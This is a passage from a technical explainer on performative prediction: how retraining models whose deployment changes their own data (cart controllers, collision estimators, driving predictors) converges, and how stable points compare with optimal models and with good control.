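In the scalar loop, a penalty can even reduce the error after deployment. Take k = 1.8, where ordinary retraining settles at θ = 0.781, and add θ² to the average squared error. After a deployment with state variance P, training minimises

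P − 2cP + c²(P + 1) + c²,

which is lowest at c = P/(P + 2). Without the penalty it was P/(P + 1), so the penalty acts as if the sensor's noise variance were 2 instead of 1.

| | No penalty | Penalty θ² |
|---|---|---|
| Stable point θ | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| State variance P | 3.56 | 1.75 |
| Slope of the retraining map | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Squared error after deployment | 0.781 | 0.716 |

The last row follows from P(1 − θ)² + θ², the error of the deployed estimate without the penalty term. A smaller weight makes the controller correct less aggressively, so the cart swings less and its position is easier to estimate.

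An engineer cannot judge the penalty from the log alone. On the data that the penalised model produces, an unpenalised refit has an error of 0.636, compared with 0.716 for the penalised model. But deploying that refit widens the swings and raises its error to 0.717, and further unpenalised retraining raises it to 0.781.

Whether shrinking θ lowers the loss depends on the loop. In the coin example, a larger θ makes the outcome easier to predict, so shrinking it raises the loss. With δ = 1, the forecast settles at θ = 0.111, and the loss is 0.213 instead of 0.188.

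### Pooling all past data

A team can also keep every log and refit on all of them with equal weight. Roboticists already pool data this way when they learn models of a machine's dynamics. For linear feedback with b below 1, the error after t rounds falls in proportion to t^(−(1−b)). Pooling therefore converges for any negative b, but it is much slower than ordinary retraining when ordinary retraining converges quickly. In the coin example, pooling needs about 350 rounds to shrink the error 500-fold, while refitting on the newest log needs four. Hardt finds the same slowdown for language models that train on an accumulating pool of human text and their own output.

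The case for pooling is that it comes with a guarantee for feedback of any strength or shape. The guarantee uses the concept of **regret** from online learning, the study of algorithms that choose a model, see a data point, and choose again. Let θ_t be the model in round t and z_t the data point it receives. After T rounds the regret is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

which is the total loss of the models actually used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps Regret(T)/T below a bound that goes to zero, even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing θ_t.

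*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Farina and Perdomo, analyzes no-regret algorithms when the data at step t is drawn from D(θ_t). If the loss is bounded and a deterministic no-regret algorithm produces models θ_1 to θ_T, then choosing one of them uniformly at random gives an approximately stable mixture. Averaged over the random data, the mixture's loss on the data it produces exceeds that of any fixed model on the same data by at most Regret(T)/T, which vanishes as T grows. The theorem holds for every distribution map, including discontinuous maps and those for which a single stable model is hard to find.

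The proof is short. Fix any competing model θ*. The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average over rounds of

E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

Add and subtract the same difference in loss for the data point z_t that actually occurred. This splits the disadvantage into two parts:

1. **The martingale term** is the average gap between the expected difference and the observed one. The earlier data completely determine θ_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so given the past each gap has mean zero. A sum of such gaps is called a martingale, and its mean is also zero.
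2. **The regret term** is the average observed difference, ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ*). By the definition of regret, it is at most Regret(T)/T.

The proof never compares the data from one model with the data from another, so it doesn't need a limit on sensitivity.

How quickly the gap closes depends on the algorithm. Let H be the largest possible gradient of the loss and R the greatest distance between two permitted parameter vectors.

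| Algorithm | Condition on the loss | Bound on the stability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all past data | γ-strongly convex | (H²/2γ)(ln T + 1)/T |
| Gradient step with η = 1/(γt) | γ-strongly convex | (H²/2γ)(ln T + 1)/T |
| Gradient step with η = R/(H√t) | convex | 1.5HR/√T |

Ordinary squared loss and log loss are not strongly convex at every data point. For these losses, the online Newton step algorithm achieves a gap proportional to d ln T/T, where d is the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether lazy gradient methods have a similar guarantee.

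These bounds apply to the average over many hypothetical runs, but a fleet goes through only one. The single-run version of the theorem adds a term that shrinks as 1/√T. With two parameters between 0 and 1, a loss between 0 and 1, 100 rounds and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.8, which leaves almost no guarantee. With 10,000 independent examples per round instead of one, the same argument would give about 0.008.

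### Where pooling settles with a cutoff

In the cutoff example, predictions of at least ½ make the outcome 0 and lower ones make it 1. With pooling, each new prediction is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 0, ½, 1/3, ½, 2/5, ½, 3/7, ½, 4/9, …

Every second prediction is ½, and the others approach ½ from below. After ten rounds, the average squared error is 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of ½ on the same outcomes. This gap of 0.19 is within the theorem's bound of 0.33. After 100 rounds, the gap is 0.025 and the bound is 0.056.

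The outcomes, however, keep alternating. If the module predicts the probability of a collision and the car brakes when the prediction is at least ½, the car always brakes with the versions that predict exactly ½ and never brakes with those that predict slightly less. The mixture is almost perfectly stable, but half of its versions prevent no collisions.

A stable model can also be inaccurate. In the runaway example, the outcome is 1 + 2θ. If θ is restricted to the range from −2 to 2 and pooling starts above −1, θ moves to 2, where the outcome is 5 and the squared error is 9. This model is stable because no permitted model would do better on those data. Deploying θ = −1 would produce an outcome of −1 and zero error.

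### What a mixture means on a vehicle

To use a stable mixture, a team draws one version at random for each deployment and keeps it long enough for the loop to settle. The theorem describes data from complete deployments, each under a single model. Drawing a new version for every camera frame would create a different control loop, with its own distribution of states. In loops with several state variables, rapid switching can destabilise a machine that each version would control safely alone.

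Averaging the versions into one model is also a different procedure. In their second 2026 paper, Farina and Perdomo prove that the averaged parameters are stable if ρ is at most 1 and the mixture satisfies a slightly stronger form of stability. If the feedback is stronger (ρ above 1), the average may be far from stable.

The guarantee limits only the average loss, so some versions can be much worse than others. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, an average gap of 0.05 over 100 versions is compatible with five versions that are as bad as possible and 95 that match the best fixed model. The uniform mixture also includes the earliest models, which the team trained on the least data. Removing bad versions afterwards is sensible, but the theorem no longer covers the remaining mixture. Restricting the parameters to a safe set before retraining starts is better. The theorem then applies within that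 set, provided the learning algorithm keeps its regret guarantee there.

The algorithms in the table also require a loss that is convex in the parameters. This rules out training all the weights of a neural network, but a team could retrain only the last layer under squared loss. Without convexity, a stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a single parameter between 0 and 1 in which every mixture has a gap of at least ¼.

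The number of deployments a procedure needs is another obstacle, since a fleet might receive a dozen releases a year. The second paper reduces this number with a cutting-plane method, which uses the average gradient estimated from each deployment to discard part of the remaining parameter range. It then calculates the weights of the mixture from the stored gradients, without further deployments. For d parameters and a gap of e, the number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/e), and no method can do much better in the worst case when e is small. This is practical for a scale and an offset but not for a million weights. The method also has to try models from across the permitted range, so every model in that range must be safe to drive with.

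### Which procedure to use

| Situation | Procedure | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback, few releases | Full refit on the newest log, or lazy deployment | Convergence if ρ < 1 | Long logs |
| Weak feedback, free releases in a simulator | Greedy deployment | Convergence if ρ < 1 | Thousands of releases |
| Successive models alternate | Fewer training steps per log, or a blend of two logs | For linear feedback, convergence if b < 1 with small enough steps, or if −2 < b < 1 with the blend | Usually slower if b is positive |
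| Successive models run away in one direction | Refit with a penalty | For linear feedback, convergence if \|b\| < 1 + δ | Biased predictions |
| Cutoffs or unknown feedback, convex loss | Pool all data and draw one version per deployment | Stable mixture for any distribution map | Many releases, and no limit on the loss of a single version |
| The same, with only a few parameters | Cutting-plane method | Stable mixture for any distribution map | Trials across the whole permitted range |

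## Comparing the stable point with the best achievable model

Most of these procedures look for a stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. Another model might still have a lower loss once deployed. In the coin example the difference was small: the stable model had a loss of 0.188, and the best achievable model had a loss of 0.183. In other systems the stable model is the worst one available.

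### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point and every performative optimum satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

As before, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map and γ is the strong convexity of the loss. L is the most a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the data that the stable model produces, that model has the lowest loss, so by strong convexity the optimum's loss is higher by at least γd²/2. Switching to the data that the optimum produces can lower the optimum's loss by at most Lεd. It must lower that loss by at least γd²/2, because the optimum's performative risk can't exceed the stable model's. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

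For the coin, with θ between 0 and ½, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2. The bound on the distance, 2Lε/γ, is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound on the difference in loss is much looser. It is 2Lε/γ times (L_θ + Lε), where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit of θ. For the coin this gives 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, about a hundred times the actual difference of 0.004. This bound is useless here, because a forecaster who always predicts ½ has a loss of only 0.25.

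L is often large because it depends on the largest possible error, however rare. Suppose a team retrains only a constant offset, in metres, that it adds to every distance estimate. If the loss is half the squared error, γ is 1 and L equals the largest possible error. When that error is 10 metres and ε is 0.1, the stable offset could be up to 2 metres from the best one. In the scalar loop neither L nor ε is finite, so the bound does not apply.

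### Why performative risk can be non-convex

Many search methods need a convex objective to ensure that moving downhill leads to the lowest point. The performative risk may not be convex, even when the loss is convex and retraining converges.

Take the coin again, but let the base effect μ be 0 and the feedback ε be 0.6, with θ between −½ and ½. (Perdomo and colleagues use a similar coin.) Retraining turns φ into 0.6φ, so it converges to θ = 0, where the model always predicts ½ and the coin is fair. The performative risk is

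PR(θ) = ¼ − 0.2θ²,

which is highest at 0. Retraining has found the worst model. At either end of the range the model predicts an outcome with certainty and is right 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.2.

The reason is that feedback enters the curvature of the performative risk twice. Write R(θ, φ) for the risk of model θ on data from model φ. With one parameter, the curvature of PR(θ) = R(θ, θ) is

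R_θθ + 2R_θφ + R_φφ,

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. The first term is at least γ. The mixed derivative R_θφ measures how much the deployed model changes the slope that training follows, and its size is at most εβ. The slope of the retraining map is −R_θφ/R_θθ, which contains the mixed derivative only once. So retraining converges if εβ is below γ, but for convexity 2εβ may have to be below γ.

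*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves the general version, which is that the performative risk is convex if the contraction factor ρ is at most ½ and the distribution map satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. Under this condition, any fixed predictor's expected loss on data from a model halfway between two others is no higher than its expected loss on an equal blend of the two models' logs, and likewise for other proportions. This makes R_φφ nonnegative.

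The performative risk can be convex even when feedback is strong. If the outcome shifts in proportion to θ and the loss is squared error, the error is linear in θ and its square is convex, however strong the shift. In the earlier runaway example, where the outcome is 1 + 2θ, the performative risk is (1 + θ)². A downhill search on this risk could find its single minimum at θ = −1, although retraining moves away from it.

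### Stable points that do badly

Miller and colleagues construct several systems in which the stable point is a poor choice. In one, the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2 and deploying θ produces the data point z = εθ, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining converges to 0, which is again the worst model. The gap in performative risk between 0 and the best model grows without limit as the permitted range of θ widens. L also grows with the range, so the distance bound does not exclude any permitted model.

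In another example, the forecast is self-fulfilling. The model predicts θx from an observed feature x, and the outcome is random with mean and standard deviation both equal to θx. Every model predicts the mean correctly, so every model is stable, but the squared error grows with θ². The optimum is θ = 0, and retraining would never move any other model towards it.

In a third example, the outcome has a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ. Retraining reaches the stable point, μ, in one round. The optimum is lower, at μ/(1 + ε²), because a smaller prediction makes the outcome less variable. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the stable model predicts 10 and has a mean squared error of 100. The optimal model predicts 5, which is 5 below the mean outcome, but its mean squared error is 50.

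### The scalar loop at k = 1.8

The scalar loop has the same problem in a milder form. The deployed error of the module is

PR(θ) = P(1 − θ)² + θ²,

where the state variance P depends on θ through the loop gain m = 1.8θ.

| | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.781 | 0.543 |
| Loop gain m | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| State variance P | 3.56 | 1.96 |
| Deployed error | 0.781 | 0.703 |
| Error of the best refit on the same log | 0.781 | 0.662 |

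The optimum gives each reading less weight than a model refitted to the optimum's own log would. As in the coin example, retraining from the optimum would undo the gain. The first refit, θ = 0.662, already has a deployed error of 0.725.

The slope of the performative risk shows what retraining leaves out. It has two parts:

PR′(θ) = [2θ − 2P(1 − θ)] + (1 − θ)² · dP/dθ.

The bracket is the effect of θ on the error with the data held fixed, and the last term is the effect of θ on the error through the change in the data. Retraining stops at the stable point, where the bracket is zero. The last term is still 0.59 there, so lowering θ by 0.01 would reduce the deployed error by about 0.006. At the optimum the two parts cancel, at −0.70 and +0.70.

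The penalty θ² from the previous section reduced the error to 0.716, most of the way to the optimum. A penalty of 0.65θ² would have made the optimum stable. But to calculate the coefficient 0.65, engineers need to know how P responds to θ, and with that knowledge they could find the optimum directly.

An optimum can also exist where there is no stable point. At k = 2.2, the best weight is about 0.45, with a deployed error of 0.80. The first model in the earlier example had a weight of 0.4545, so it was almost the best possible. Four rounds of retraining then made the loop unstable.

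### Following the full slope

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate both parts of the slope and take gradient steps using their sum. They estimate the part for the fit from the latest log, as in ordinary training. For the other part, they assume that engineers know the form of the distribution, such as a bell curve, and that only a few quantities f(θ), such as its mean, depend on the model. They estimate f from each log, compare the estimates across recent deployments to find how fast f changes with θ, and then use the known form to calculate the effect on the average loss. With p parameters, the comparison needs at least p earlier deployments that differ in independent directions.

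In the scalar loop, the quantity to track is the state variance P. If engineers deploy the stable model and then one with θ = 0.75, P falls from 3.56 to 3.22, a rate of about 11.2 per unit of θ. Multiplying this rate by (1 − θ)² gives 0.54, close to the exact value of 0.59. Because the performative risk is convex wherever the loop is stable, further steps of a suitable size would lead to the optimum.

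Knowing the form of the distribution also reduces the amount of data needed. The engineers need about 6,300 independent frames per log, or under two hours at one frame per second, for the change in P to be four times its standard error. Comparing the two deployed errors directly would take about 131,000 frames per model, or 36 hours, because the errors differ by only 0.017.

Choosing the step size involves the same compromise between noise and curvature as measuring the feedback coefficient. The convergence proof by Izzo and colleagues covers one parameter and a bell-shaped distribution with fixed variance, and assumes that the performative risk is convex. In their simulated spam filter, the method's loss was about 9% lower than that of gradient steps that ignore the response. In a simulated regression, where the stable point was far from the optimum, it reduced the loss by more than a factor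 of ten. Both simulations used the form of distribution that the method assumes, which favours it. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), the team later extended the method to slow responses, in which the data also depend on the state before deployment.

### Modelling the response first

Miller and colleagues instead learn the response before they optimise. They assume each data point equals a base value plus a shift Mθ, where the matrix M is unknown. They deploy randomly chosen models and estimate M by least squares, then deploy the model θ = 0 to collect base values. With these values and the estimate of M, they can estimate the performative risk of any other model without deploying it.

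For d parameters and an excess loss of Δ, this takes a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, if each data point has about d dimensions. Derivative-free methods, which randomly perturb the model and compare the deployed losses, take about d²/Δ² samples. Ignoring constants, if d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, the first approach takes a thousand samples and derivative-free methods take a million.

In the credit-scoring simulation, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. At a feedback strength of 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning. Greedy and lazy deployment did worse than the two-stage method even at a strength of 0.0001, which Miller and colleagues take as evidence against stable points. That seems doubtful because, if they used the same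 penalty on the weights as the original simulation, the distance bound puts the stable weights within about 0.4% of the optimal ones. Greedy and lazy deployment had probably not converged.

A response model is never exactly right. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, prove that the excess loss of the resulting model is at most

2(misspecification error + statistical error).

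The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk under the best response model in the chosen family. More data do not reduce it. The statistical error shrinks as 1/√n for a broad class of problems.

A wrong response model can still lead to a nearly optimal forecast. Lin and Zrnic consider a coin that comes up 1 with probability ½ + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, and fit a straight line to the response. With μ = η = 0.1 and unlimited data, the optimum calculated from the fitted line is 0.635, compared with a true optimum of 0.634 and a stable point of 0.595.

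This approach suits machines well because engineers often know the equations of motion. In the scalar loop, suppose their simulator uses a gain of 1.6 when the real gain is 1.8. Optimizing in the simulator would give θ = 0.57, which has a deployed error of 0.705 on the real cart, compared with 0.703 for the optimum.

The simulator must evaluate each candidate on the data that the candidate produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that simple retraining would work well when a team can simulate the distribution map, but retraining inside a perfect simulator of the cart would still settle at 0.781.

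*Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) adds a small module to a deep network. The module predicts how the next deployment will change the frequency of each class and adjusts the network's outputs accordingly, leaving the pretrained part unchanged. The paper also uses the module to choose among candidate models before deployment. The method handles only label shift, so it would not suit a camera whose view of each object also changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists distributionally robust optimisation as another option when the assumed map may differ from the true one.

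### Searching without convexity

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, treat the search as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries options one at a time and incurs a higher loss when it picks a bad one. They evaluate a search by its performative regret, the sum of PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO) over all deployments.

An ordinary bandit method learns only the loss of the option it tried. Here a log from model φ also shows how any other model θ would do on the same data, and the sensitivity limits how much the data could change. So

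Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

If the lower limit for one model is above the upper limit for another, engineers can discard the first without deploying it. Suppose they deploy the stable model, 0.25, for the original coin. On the log from that deployment, a model at distance d from 0.25 has a risk of 0.1875 + d², so its performative risk is at least 0.1875 + d² − 0.2d. This exceeds 0.1875, the stable model's own performative risk, whenever d is above 0.2. Engineers can therefore rule out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45 after one deployment.

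The method does not need convexity, but it needs valid values for L and the worst-case sensitivity ε. The search also takes many more deployments as parameters are added. After T deployments, the guaranteed excess loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and may be smaller. Halving the guaranteed excess loss therefore takes 16 times as many deployments when d = 2 and about 4,000 times as many when d = 10. By contrast, the cutting-plane method in Farina and Perdomo's second 2026 paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, finds a stable mixture in a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

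| Method | What engineers must know | What they must deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient steps (Izzo and colleagues) | The form of the data distribution; convex performative risk for the guarantee | About one earlier model per parameter, then one per step |
| Derivative-free search | Convex performative risk | Many random variations of the current model |
| Response model first (Miller and colleagues; Lin and Zrnic) | A family of response models close to the truth | A varied set of models at the start |
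| Bandit search (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | L and ε | Models from every region not yet discarded |

### The cost of trying different models on a machine

All four methods require engineers to deploy models they expect to perform worse than the current one. Trying a poor distance estimator may make a vehicle hit something, which is more serious than the money a bank loses by trying a poor scoring model. Regret is a weak measure of that harm because it is a sum of prediction losses.

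The standard designs can be unsafe as written. Miller and colleagues draw their trial models from a normal distribution centred on zero and then deploy θ = 0. In the scalar loop, the controller never corrects at θ = 0, so the cart drifts away. At k = 1.8, any weight above 1.11 also makes the loop unstable. The loop is stable at θ = 1, but the state variance rises to 11.8, so the swings are about two and a half times as wide as at the optimum.

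Engineers can restrict the trials to a range in which they have checked the controller, but this makes the estimates noisier. If the response is curved, they also have to extrapolate to models outside that range. Each trial must last until the loop has settled, so even ten trials are slow if the response takes weeks. A simulator reduces the number of trials on the real machine, and a few cautious deployments can then test its predicted response.

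Finding the optimum is worth the extra effort only if it is much better than the stable point. At k = 1.8, moving from the stable point to the optimum can reduce the prediction error by 10%, and using the simulator with the wrong gain achieved nearly all of that reduction without any trials on the cart.

### Stability caused by missing data

A model can also be stable because its deployment prevents engineers from seeing its mistakes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

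Suppose a robot has a module that estimates the probability of hitting the frame of a narrow doorway, and the robot enters only if the estimate is below 0.1. If the true probability is 0.02 but the module estimates 0.3, the robot stays out. The log then contains no attempts to enter, so the loss on the log does not depend on the estimate for doorways. Retraining leaves the estimate at 0.3 unless learning from other images changes it.

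Retraining preserves unjustified caution but corrects the opposite mistake, unjustified confidence. If the true collision probability is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.05, the robot enters doorways and hits some frames, and the next module learns from those collisions to avoid doorways.

When another part of the machine keeps it out of a region, the module's hidden error there can be in either direction. For example, the car that always stops three metres from obstacles could have a module that badly overestimates distances at one metre, and nobody would notice until a new planner brought the car closer.

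A low performative risk does not rule out such errors either, because it is an average over the same data. The errors can even lower it. Suppose the average squared error on the rest of the robot's log is 0.01. A module with the correct estimate for doorways adds examples with an average squared error of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, which raises the overall average. The module that wrongly keeps the robot out therefore has the lower performative risk, and minimising that risk would select it, even though the robot may be unable to do its job.

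*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which predictions change both the training sample and the wider population. In the paper's worst case, the sample comes to agree with the predictions while the population becomes less consistent with them. The paper's guarantees weaken as the predictions change more of the data. A fleet trained in one city could face this problem if its own driving has influenced the data logged there.

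More data from the same deployment do not help, so engineers have to get examples from the avoided region another way, such as from recordings of human operators, a simulator, or supervised trials at low speed. For the doorway, 20 supervised attempts would be enough to expose the error. The chance of at most one contact in those attempts would be below 1% if the true probability of contact were 0.3, and 94% if it were 0.02.

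## Checking that lower prediction error gives better control

Performative risk measures how well a module predicts, but people judge the machine by how well its controller works. In the scalar loop, the controller's job is to keep the state x near zero, so the state variance P is a natural measure of its performance, where lower is better. The table compares three models at k = 1.8.

| Model | θ | Loop gain m | Prediction error after deployment | State variance P |
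|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for control | 0.343 | 0.62 | 0.816 | 1.62 |
| Performative optimum | 0.543 | 0.98 | 0.703 | 1.96 |
| Stable point | 0.781 | 1.41 | 0.781 | 3.56 |

The stable model predicts slightly better than the model with θ = 0.343, but its state variance is more than twice as large. Even the performative optimum, which has the lowest prediction error, is not the best model for control.

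Retraining can therefore worsen control of the cart while reducing prediction error both on the training log and after deployment. Suppose engineers deploy θ = 0.343 and refit the module on the resulting log. The new model has θ = 0.618 and lowers the error on that log from 0.816 to 0.618. After deployment, its error is 0.713, still below the old model's 0.816, but the state variance rises from 1.62 to 2.27.

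### Why the better predictor gives worse control

Write x̂ = θs for the module's estimate. The next state is x' = x − kx̂ + w, so once the loop has settled,

P = 1 + average of (x − kx̂)².

The prediction error is the average of (x − x̂)². If k were 1, the prediction error and the variance would differ only by the constant 1, and retraining would settle at a loop gain of 0.618, which gives the lowest possible variance.

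At k = 1.8 the controller subtracts 1.8 times the estimate, so

x' = (x − x̂) − 0.8x̂ + w.

The next state consists of the prediction error, an overcorrection of 0.8x̂ and the random push. At the stable point the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, because the estimate is the best fit to its own data. The variances therefore add to 3.56, with 0.78 from the error, 1.78 from the overcorrection and 1 from the push. Retraining minimises only the error, although the overcorrection contributes more than twice as much variance. With θ = 0.343 the module outputs only about 56% of the best estimate, which makes its predictions worse but compensates for a controller that reacts too strongly.

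The fault is in the controller, so it remains if a team retrains the module without changing the controller. A more accurate module can make the fault's effects worse.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave this kind of problem its name. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict how a machine responds to commands and uses those predictions to choose commands. The paper describes two separate optimisation problems that alternate, one for prediction accuracy and one for the reward from the commands. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that prediction accuracy often does not correlate with how good the chosen commands are.

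### A theorem for a predictor that feeds a controller

Under some conditions, however, good predictions lead to good control. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) contains the theorem closest to the case of a retrained module. The predictor is a dynamics model, which predicts the machine's next state from the current state and command. After each fit, an optimiser calculates a new controller for the learned model. The theorem is "agnostic", meaning that the true dynamics need not belong to the class of models.

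The simplest procedure fits the model once. Engineers collect transitions from an **exploration distribution**, such as recordings of an expert pilot, fit the best model to them, and calculate a controller π̂. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of controller π, where the cost of each later step counts κ times as much as that of the step before, with κ < 1. For any other controller π′,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + o + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · e.

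The terms are:

- o, the amount by which π′ is cheaper than π̂ according to the learned model, which is at most zero if the optimiser found the best controller;
- e, the model's average error on the exploration data, measured as the L₁ distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state;
- c(π), the largest ratio between how often π produces a combination of state and command and how often the exploration data contain it;
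- H = κR/(1 − κ)², where R is the range of the cost per step.

The true cost of a controller π differs from its cost in the model by at most H/2 times the model's error on the states π visits. That error is at most c(π) times the error on the exploration data. Adding the resulting limits for π̂ and π′, plus o for the comparison between their costs in the model, gives the bound.

The guarantee weakens as the mismatch factor c(π̂) grows. If the new controller spends half its time in a region that supplies only 1% of the exploration data, c(π̂) is at least 50. Ross and Bagnell point out that this is likely in practice, because a model with little data on a region may greatly underestimate its cost, and the optimiser then favours controllers that go there. Engineers don't know π̂ when they collect the data, so the safest choice is often to explore all states and commands uniformly, but c(π̂)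 then grows with the number of states and commands. If they can only record an existing controller, c(π̂) can be infinite, and the new controller can be arbitrarily worse than the old one. Ross and Bagnell also construct examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof could not remove the factor.

### Adding data from the current controller

Ross and Bagnell remove the mismatch factor by repeating three steps:

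1. Calculate a controller for the current model.
2. Collect new transitions, half of them by running this controller and half from the exploration distribution.
3. Add them to all earlier data and refit the model.

For both the best controller in the resulting sequence and a uniform mixture of all of them, the cost is at most

J(π′) + o + c(π′) · H · (e_class + r),

where o is now an average over the rounds. The lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on the pooled data is e_class, and r is the average regret, which vanishes under a no-regret algorithm, as in the general theorem for pooled data.

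The factor c(π̂) is gone because each controller now supplies half of the data in its own round. The model's error on the pooled data is the average of its error on the exploration data and its error on the states that the current controller visits, so if the pooled error is low, both are low. The factor c(π′) remains, so the theorem guarantees good performance only relative to controllers that the exploration data cover. The ideal exploration data therefore come from a controller that is already nearly optimal.

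The exploratory half matters because a model that cannot fit everything will be less accurate on rare data. If only a share s of the data is exploratory, with s below ½, then by the same argument the error term is 1/(2s) times as large. A team that records an expert in the first of 100 equal rounds and then logs only its own controller ends up with s = 0.01, which makes the error term 50 times as large. Most fleets collect data this way, since they log whatever the deployed module and controller produce.

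The last model, which a team would normally deploy, has no general guarantee. Ross and Bagnell bound its cost only if the distributions of states and commands settle into a small region, and they don't prove that this happens. Even if the distributions eventually stay within an L₁ distance of 0.1 of some fixed distribution, the last controller can still be worse than the mixture by up to 10% of the full range of total cost. To use the best controller instead, engineers have to test every controller in the sequence.

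The bound is also too loose to be a numerical safety margin. With κ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total cost lies between 0 and 100, and H is 9,900. Even with c(π′) = 1, an L₁ error of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 99. Engineers cannot measure the L₁ error directly, because they observe single transitions and not whole distributions, but they can minimise the log loss. If the learned model's log loss exceeds the true model's by d, the L₁ error is at most √(2d), so halving this limit requires reducing d to a quarter of its value.

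The theorem is more useful for diagnosis. If the method fails to find a good controller even though the optimiser works well and the exploration data cover good behaviour, then no model in the class fits the pooled data well, and the team needs a better class. By contrast, a model fitted once on exploration data can have a low training error and still give bad control.

All of this is consistent with the scalar loop. The theorem assumes that an optimiser recalculates the controller for each new model, whereas the cart keeps k = 1.8 whatever the module does, so the theorem's o can stay large however accurate the predictions become. The cart's cost is also unbounded, and its module estimates the current state instead of predicting the next one.

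### Tests on a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds under random forces. They fitted linear models and collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without a control delay and 100 with a one-step delay. The delay made the test harder because a model based only on the current state could not represent it.

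They tried three sources of exploration data: small random deviations from the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its commands. For each source, they compared the repeated procedure with a single fit on an equal amount of exploration data. They also tested an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which uses expert data only in the first round. They ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

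The repeated procedure beat the single fit with every source of exploration data, and found a good controller sooner. The single fit did well with only one of the three sources in each version of the task, so using it would have required guessing the right source in advance. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then plateaued, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of further exploration data. The repeated procedure eventually did better than the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation around the hover state. This approximation was less accurate when noise and delay pushed the helicopter far from hover.

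The other task was to circle an axis four times with the nose pointing inwards. The team collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds, and the ranking was the same. In these experiments the latest controller performed about as well as the theoretical guarantee for the best controller or the mixture. The team recalculated the controller after every fit in both tasks, so the results support the way the method collects data, but they don't show that refitting helps when the controller stays fixed.

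### Prediction accuracy and driving performance

Driving studies use larger models to test the link between prediction accuracy and control. Many measure accuracy by displacement error, the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the path the vehicle took.

Tran and colleagues trained predictors on data from a traffic simulator and then ran eight of them inside two planners, with 50 scenarios for each predictor. The first planner avoided the predicted paths, and the second also planned for uncertainty. They scored driving as an average of safety, speed and comfort. Displacement error on the fixed dataset had no significant correlation with this score. The correlation was much stronger when they measured the same error while each predictor was running in the planner. They calculated that this change explained 77% of the inconsistency between prediction accuracy and driving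 score for the first planner and 70% for the second.

The error measured during driving is an estimate of performative risk, so these results support judging a predictor on data from its own deployment. However, this error doesn't capture how a predictor's running time affects planning. With the more sophisticated planner and little time to plan, faster predictors ranked higher. Constant-velocity extrapolation, which takes a millisecond, scored 0.753, while a neural network that took 24 milliseconds scored 0.637. With 30 times as much planning time, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. A team that retrains a larger network to reduce the error could therefore lose more driving performance from the delay than it gains from the accuracy.

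*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tests several predictors in two other planners, using 50 interactive scenes of 15 seconds each. The simple planner uses only the most probable forecast for each vehicle, while the contingency planner prepares for several. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene with an at-fault collision scores 0.

| Predictor | Displacement error on test data (m) | Score with simple planner | Score with contingency planner |
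|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future (perfect forecast) | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MotionTransformer | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MotionTransformer, 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
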